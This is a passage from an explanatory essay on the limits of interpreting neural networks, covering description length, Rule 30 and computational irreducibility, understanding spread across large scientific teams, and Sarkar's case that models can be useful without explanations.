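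High complexity does not rule out a useful explanation either. Suppose a string of 1,000 bits contains 900 ones, placed at random. Its shortest program will usually be about 470 bits long, almost half the length of the string. But the three-word description "nearly all ones" is enough to predict nine bits in ten correctly. The rest of the program records the positions of the zeros, which may not matter.

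Researchers don't yet know how much of a large network's behaviour has a short explanation. Some of it clearly does. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours. It turns each number into angles and combines them with the rules of trigonometry. Other behaviour, such as recalling thousands of people's birthdays, clearly has no short exact description, because no rule generates the dates. A reader loses little by not having one, since "it has memorised a list" explains what the network is doing.

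The worrying possibility is an intermediate one, in which a model relies on thousands of small, overlapping rules of thumb with exceptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that networks sometimes use "bags of faulty heuristics". Researchers have found genuine algorithms in other cases, but nobody knows how much of a large language model works in each way.

Pessimists are also unlikely to settle the question with a proof. In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that any consistent set of axioms has a cut-off length, roughly the number of bits needed to state the axioms in a program. Nobody can use those axioms to prove that a particular string's complexity is above the cut-off. A large network is much longer than the axioms mathematicians normally use. Finding a short description of a network would prove that one exists, but years of failed searching would not rule one out.

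### When nobody can skip ahead

A system can have a short description and still be hard to predict. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of predicting its outcome takes much less work than running it step by step.

His best-known example is a pattern called Rule 30. It begins with a long row of white squares with one black square in the middle. In each row after that, a square's colour depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. The new square is black if only the left neighbour is black, or if the left neighbour is white and at least one of the other two squares is black.

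From the starting row onwards, the middle square is black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, black, black. The colours continue with no obvious pattern. The known way to find the colour in row one billion is to work through the rows before it. Wolfram suspects that no real shortcut exists, and in 2019 he offered a prize to anyone who could settle the question.

A slightly different rule shows what a shortcut looks like. If a new square is black when exactly one of its two neighbours was black, the pattern is always symmetrical. The middle square's neighbours always match, so the middle square is white in every row after the first. Anyone who sees this can immediately predict the colour of the middle square in row one billion.

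*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) gives a physical example of the same kind of difficulty. Newton's laws govern three bodies that attract one another, but no general formula gives their positions at a given time. Scientists have to approximate the motion numerically in many small steps, and an accurate account of the result has to refer to those steps as well as the laws.

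Irreducibility limits prediction more than it limits understanding. Someone who knows Rule 30 can explain why any square is black from the three squares above it, and can say how the next row would differ if one of those three changed. An AI system would also have to work through the rows to predict a later one, so the limit isn't specific to people. Vlerick and Boudry exclude such cases from cognitive closure because the obstacle lies in the thing being studied rather than in the mind studying it.

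A computer can run all the layers of a language model in a fraction of a second, so irreducibility is not a problem for a single step. It may become one when thousands of agents exchange messages for days. If their joint behaviour is irreducible, we can learn what they will do only by letting them do it, preferably in a sealed test environment.

### Spreading the understanding over a group

People can also accept that no one person understands a subject completely, as they already do in large scientific fields. Boudry and colleagues observe that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle physicists detected in 2012, but that the scientific community does. The paper in which two teams combined their measurements of the particle's mass lists more than 5,000 authors.

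The group's knowledge amounts to understanding because its members can answer what-if questions together. If someone asks how a weaker magnet would have affected the result, an engineer can say how much less the particles' paths would have bent. An analyst can then work out how much less precise the measurement would have been, and a theorist can say which conclusions would no longer hold. Each of them knows what to pass on to the next. Experts who each knew one part of a neural network could do the same only if the network had parts with clear connections between them, and the networks researchers have studied are much less neatly organised than a particle detector.

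Even when this arrangement works, no single person understands the whole. Every member has to trust colleagues whose work they can't judge. A connection between two specialities goes unnoticed unless someone knows enough about both to look for it. The arrangement also helps less with urgent decisions, because an official who has to approve or stop an AI system's action can't assemble 5,000 specialists first.

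### Useful without an explanation

Sarkar proposes to lower the standard further. People can absorb only so much from an explanation, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. GPT-3's weights take up 2.8 trillion bits, at 16 bits each. A 300-page book carries about 450,000 bits, at one bit per character, so a book about GPT-3 could include only one part in 6 million. Sarkar concludes that explanations will probably fail to keep up with the growing complexity of models, but thinks this matters less than people fear.

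The argument is that a model can be useful before anyone explains it, and even if it is wrong. For centuries astronomers accurately predicted the planets' positions with a theory that wrongly put the Earth at the centre and used epicycles, small circles whose centres moved along larger ones. A program that corrects spelling but doesn't know technical terms is also useful, because its user can fix those by hand. Sarkar cites interviews and diary studies in which people who used media recommendations and search suggestions rarely wanted explanations, and sometimes found them not worth the effort of reading. Explanations also cost money to develop and run, and most uses of AI have low stakes.

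The argument for relying on a model's record is convincing for spelling and film recommendations, where the user sees a mistake at once and can correct it. But people who rely only on the record get no warning that the model is about to stop working because circumstances have changed. An astronomer using epicycles could predict where Mars would be the following spring, but could not predict the path of a spacecraft sent there.

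Sarkar agrees that explanation is essential where errors have serious consequences, and notes that larger models tend to be more general, so people may use the same one for trivial and important work. People may come to trust a model because it suggests films well and then have it read their medical scans, but its record with films is little guide to how well it will read scans.
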